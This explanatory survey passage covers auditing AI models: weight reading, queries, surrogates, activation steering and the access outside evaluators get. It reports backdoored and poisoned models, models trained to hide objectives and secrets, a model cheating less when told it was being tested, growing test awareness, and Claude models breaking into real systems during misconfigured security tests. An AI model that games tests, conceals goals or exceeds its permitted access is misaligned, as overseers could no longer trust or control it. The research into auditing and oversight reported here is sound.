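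Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, ran a planted-flaw test on small networks that check radiotherapy requests against four written rules. Given the weights but no tools, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 damaged networks. Simple statistics on the weights, chosen to suit the flaws, found 15 of them. Claude did worse on sound networks, clearing only two of five without being forced to give a verdict.

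Claude also queried some of the networks without seeing the weights. With at most 150 requests, it found the hidden rule or shifted threshold in all five networks it examined that had one, taking no more than three minutes for each. Reading the weights usually took longer. Since the intended rules could be written as code, the quickest method was to compare the networks' decisions with them directly, which separated every damaged network from every sound one in 0.4 seconds.

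### Repairs and hidden triggers

Editing a model requires access to its weights. In the radiotherapy study, Claude repaired all 16 networks whose flaw it had found, changing a median of 3 of the 433 weights and biases, few enough for an engineer to check by hand. Some repairs used such large weights that they failed in the 16-bit arithmetic many systems use, and the network then approved every request. In Liu and Yang's companion study, repair was Astra's weakest task. Its best attempts to correct the scores of one group also changed other patients' scores, and a short script did slightly better.

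Access to the weights might also help find a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, since a limited set of queries may never include that trigger. The evidence so far is modest. Nusrat and Nusrat planted a trigger in three networks, and Claude found one trigger by reading the weights and a different one by querying. Nusrat and Nusrat point out that an attacker can also hide a trigger from any efficient inspection of the weights.

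In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read weights and tested it on tiny text classifiers with about 2,000 weights. For the simplest kind of backdoor, it caught 94% of the affected networks but also flagged 20% of the sound ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, more than 95% of the model's alarms would be false.

Goworek and colleagues tried much larger models. They trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra received pairs of models, one poisoned and one clean, and had to tell which was which. It could read the weights but not run any code. It chose correctly 10 times out of 10 when the poison had been present throughout training, and 7 times out of 10 when the poison came only at the end. Guessing would get at least 7 right 17%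 of the time. Astra never identified the keyword or the gibberish.

They also tested *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change how a language model behaves. In 23 of 32 attempts, Astra picked out an adapter that made the model lie or run scams, but without working out what the adapter did. When the harmful adapter had a hidden keyword, Astra chose correctly in 30 of 64 attempts, no better than guessing.

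## Comparisons of access in large language models

The keywords that Astra failed to find belonged to language models, which take text as input instead of a row of named values. The hospital's diabetes model has four features, and a program can draw a curve for each. A language model can receive information about the same patient as a table, a doctor's letter or an anxious email from a relative, and no fixed list of features covers all of these.

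No one can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If each word of a 20-word question could be any of 10,000 common words, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible questions. Most would be nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to test.

The answers also vary, because language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones. Suppose a model's risk estimates for one patient have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a doctor who lowers the glucose value in the input and sees the estimate fall by 4 points has learned little. Averaging ten answers to each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.3 points.

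### Edits and surrogates for text

Users can probe a text model by rewording its input. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-source program from Google that runs in a browser. It is designed to help users find out why a model made a prediction, when it performs poorly and what happens when someone makes a controlled change to the input. The program can generate edited versions of a text and show results for a whole data set. One case study measures gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. A user could, for example, change "he" to "she" in a sentence about a surgeon and a nurse and check whether the system picks a different person.

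Following one or more features across a range of values takes more preparation, because someone has to define the features first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, did this for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. They chose 20 known risk factors and simulated 20,000 patients by drawing each factor from a broad distribution. They described each patient in sentences and asked each of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a risk estimate ten times. They then fitted a linear regression to each model's 200,000 answers, producing a surrogate with one coefficient for each risk factor.

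Most effects had the same direction in GPT-4, Claude and Gemini but differed in size. Claude's coefficient for waist-hip ratio was 9.3 times as large as GPT-4's, while Gemini's was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Higher uric acid, an established risk factor, raised the estimates of GPT-4 and Claude but lowered Gemini's.

A second experiment concerned kidney function, which doctors estimate from age, sex and a blood test. An equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, an adjustment that medical consensus has since rejected. Han and colleagues simulated another 20,000 patients, each described as White or Black, and measured the multiplier in each model's answers:

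| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | An estimate of 50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 57.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 50.4 |

Overestimating kidney function can hide kidney disease and delay treatment. Earlier researchers had found that language models often recommend race-based equations when asked how to estimate kidney function, but a few such answers do not show how much race changes a patient's estimate. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the figures are useful mainly as a demonstration of the method.

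The evidence that the surrogates are faithful is less convincing. Han and colleagues tested the heart-disease surrogates on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study, and found that the surrogates ranked people by risk slightly better than a standard clinical formula. This shows that the surrogates predict illness, but a user who wants to understand GPT-4 needs to know how closely its surrogate copies it. Han and colleagues also noticed that the language models' answers clustered around particular values, while the surrogates' estimates were smooth. They count the smoothness as an advantage. It does help prediction, but it also means that the surrogates' estimates differ from the answers patients would get from the language models.

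### How much access auditors need

Han and colleagues could measure the effect of race because they had thought to include it. They acknowledge that finding no bias does not show that a model has none, since the auditor may have chosen the wrong features. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make this a central objection to auditing by queries. They distinguish four kinds of access:

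| Access | What auditors can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs for any inputs they choose |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability of each possible next word |
| White-box | The weights, the activations (the numbers passing through the network) and the freedom to retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

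As with the models described earlier, queries can prove that a model has a failure, but cannot prove that it has none. Queries also test a product as a whole, so if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a tester cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone gets round the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

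With white-box access, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards failure, rather than finding them by trial and error. They can also retrain the model on a few examples, which can bring back a harmful ability that safety training suppressed but did not remove. This shows what someone who stole the weights could do.

Casper and colleagues give *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions, as an example of what internals might reveal. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for pandering in its conversations. An auditor who can also see the activations could check whether they represent the user as liberal or conservative. If they do not, the model cannot adapt its answers to that fact. However, failing to find this information would not prove that it is absent, because the model might store it in a form that the auditor's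 method cannot detect.

White-box access gives less of an advantage for text than for images. A program can brighten a pixel by 1% but cannot make a similarly small change to a word, so the calculations that work well on images need approximations for text. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective.

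Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least be able to query the model. Their main reason is that queries test the released model directly. The same training data, training procedure or network design can produce many different models, so none of these determines how the released one behaves. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its weights to being able to inspect the car's parts as well.

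Black-box audits also take few resources to repeat and reveal few trade secrets. Cen and Alur think that one standard audit could serve many systems, because black-box audits work with any model. They add that auditors often do not need access to everything behind a model.

Querying a model cannot reveal its developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An audit of the training objective might have made the company justify the weighting much earlier.

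Cen and Alur also show how legal rules affect access. If the law presumes that a system complies, the auditor has to prove otherwise, and the company gains by disclosing as little as possible. If the law presumes the opposite, the company has a reason to hand over whatever would convince the auditor.

Companies worry that wider access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the company's premises. In other fields, the International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts and conflict-of-interest rules.

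Both papers favour giving auditors more than query access in some cases, and disagree mainly about how often. Experiments that compare different kinds of access to the same models can help settle this.

### Finding a secret

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment does not show which made the difference.

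Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, separated querying a model from inspecting its internals more cleanly. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another obeyed an encoded instruction in its input, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, received the output of one inspection technique and had to guess the secret. The tests used 1,000 to 1,600 question-and-answer pairs for each kind of model.

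The white-box techniques translated the activations into words, either by reading off the words a middle layer favoured or by splitting the activations into labelled parts. When the audited model was answering ordinary questions, this information improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from a copy without the secret did not help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

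Black-box techniques did best when the auditor asked about the secret directly. The strongest uncovered the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. They needed more control over the text than an ordinary chat window gives, but no access to the model's internals. White-box techniques helped less, probably because a model can refuse a question without using the secret, leaving little trace of it in the activations. Almost no technique worked well on the secret word, although combining techniques improved the results.

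In an earlier draft of the study, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two of the models on little besides the secret. This left unusually strong traces in the activations and made the white-box techniques look far better than they were on the secret word. They corrected this by mixing in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation. Anyone who plants flaws in models risks making the same mistake.

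They also point out that a person might have extracted these secrets through a longer conversation, and that a single round of training created them. A secret that emerged gradually during normal training might be spread more widely through the network and harder to find. The result therefore shows that good queries can beat current white-box tools on simple secrets, but not that a model's internals are unnecessary.

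### Finding a bias

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, found a clearer benefit from access to models' internals. They tested language models on simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. For credit, they described 1,000 loan applicants in words and asked each model whether each applicant was a good or bad risk. To avoid the randomness of single answers, they calculated a score from the probabilities of the words "Good" and "Bad". If "Bad" had a probability of 0.30 and "Good" 0.45, the score was 0.30/(0.30 + 0.45) = 0.40. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, even calculating this score needs grey-box access.

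The usual black-box test changes "female" to "male" in the description and compares the scores. Cyberey and colleagues' alternative, called *activation steering*, changes the activations instead:

1. Collect the activations at one layer for many sentences with feminine or masculine associations, and find the direction that separates them.
2. Take an applicant's description with no stated gender and remove whatever its activations already contain along that direction.
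3. Add a chosen amount of the direction, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, and let the remaining layers produce a score.
4. Fit a straight line to the scores. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

If h is the list of activations, v the direction at its chosen scale, v̂ the same direction with length 1, and ρ the amount of it already present, the altered activations are

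h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv,

where λ is the amount added. This is like an ICE curve whose feature lies inside the network.

In some models, steering showed a bias that the usual test had missed. Cyberey and colleagues then tried a different black-box test, in which they gave the applicants first names instead of a stated gender. They used American birth records to choose names that nearly always belong to one sex. In the table, a negative number means the model was less likely to call women a bad risk.

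| Model | Stated gender changed | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3, trained on financial text | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

The numbers are percentage points, but the last column is a slope, so only its direction and rough size can be compared with the others. For Llama 3.1, the internals were most useful for showing that changing the stated gender was the wrong edit. Changing the names instead revealed most of the missed bias from inputs and outputs alone. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that black-box tests cannot fully assess a model, because nobody can list every word that hints at gender. The result also depends heavily on which names are used, since adding names whose holders are about 90% one sex shrank the figure for Llama 3.1 from −4.26 to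 −1.26.

Names carry information besides gender. Adding names changed the influence of other details, such as the length of an applicant's employment, by up to 0.07 on a scale where 1 means that one detail explains all the variation in scores. Steering changed it by at most 0.01, so it came closer to changing gender alone.

The simulated trials are harder to interpret. The only evidence against each defendant was something they had said, in either African American or mainstream American English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, the dialect changed the conviction rate by 2.9 points, while steering towards the Black racial direction gave a sensitivity of 19.7. A second steering direction, found from different texts, gave only 4.6. Stating the defendant's race moved the rate 14.7 points the other way, with fewer convictions for people described as Black.

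Cyberey and colleagues treat the disagreement between the black-box tests as a weakness of the method, but the model may treat a stated race and a dialect differently. If so, both results describe how it would treat real defendants. Steering may produce activations that no real text would, the same kind of extrapolation that distorts partial dependence curves, so its largest effects need to be confirmed with black-box tests.

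### Models that recognise a test

Cen and Alur argue that AI systems suit black-box audits because, unlike a company's hiring staff, they cannot behave differently for the auditor. This is true of the hospital's forest, which returns the same score whether a doctor or an inspector enters the patient's data. It is no longer safe to assume this of language models, because the wording of a test can reveal that it is a test. If "looks like a test" is treated as a feature, it may interact with everything else in the input, and the auditor sees only the cases where it is present.

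The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) that the most advanced models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its pre-release testing also indicates a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. The concern also applies to models in use, where developers often have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning so that they can stop it before it causes harm.

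Recognising a test matters most if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor peralice, reports a small experiment that measured this with queries alone. The task offered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an obvious way to cheat, and it did so in 34% of attempts. When one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one line in one artificial task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its low cheating rate on peralice's tests probably understates its tendency to cheat.

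White-box methods can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one such measurement, from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how clearly the activations linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not estimate whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust the other results.

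Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared models' answers with their activations on the same 400 texts, half from tests and half from real use. Eleven open models classified the texts as one or the other, and Manek used a *probe*, a simple calculation on the activations, to separate the two groups. For ten of the eleven models, the probe's AUC was higher than the accuracy of the model's answers. For the smallest Llama model, the AUC was 0.87 and the answers were right 51% of the time, about as often as guessing.

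The real gap is probably smaller. Manek reports the probe's score at its best layer, which was chosen on the same texts, and AUC is a more forgiving measure than accuracy. The smallest Llama also gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

Current audits still have some value despite test awareness. For the May report, researchers at AISI interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. They concluded that existing techniques still largely work, but depend on properties that future models may lack, such as reasoning in readable text and activations that people can interpret. Losing interpretable activations would limit white-box auditors too. The experts disagreed about how much staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave reveal about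 its behaviour elsewhere.

### What outside evaluators receive

At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators could do little more than query the models they tested. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often gave evaluators only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and days instead of weeks for testing. AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

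The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, without saying exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Queries with minimal information might be enough for a small update to an existing model, while a large jump in ability would call for some internal information and substantial documentation. Full white-box access would suit cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation. They expect longer access to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators could rerun doubtful tests.

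Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade whole audits on four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. They recommend the second level, which uses more confidential information and relies less on the companies' own statements, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels, the highest of which would rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. They also want audits to cover security, staff decisions and models used only inside the company, none of which an outsider can examine by querying a public product.

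Outsiders' requests for records can also expose what a company's own checks have missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some of the tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident among them. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Records were needed to establish that the four break-ins had happened, because querying the released models could have shown only that they were capable of them.
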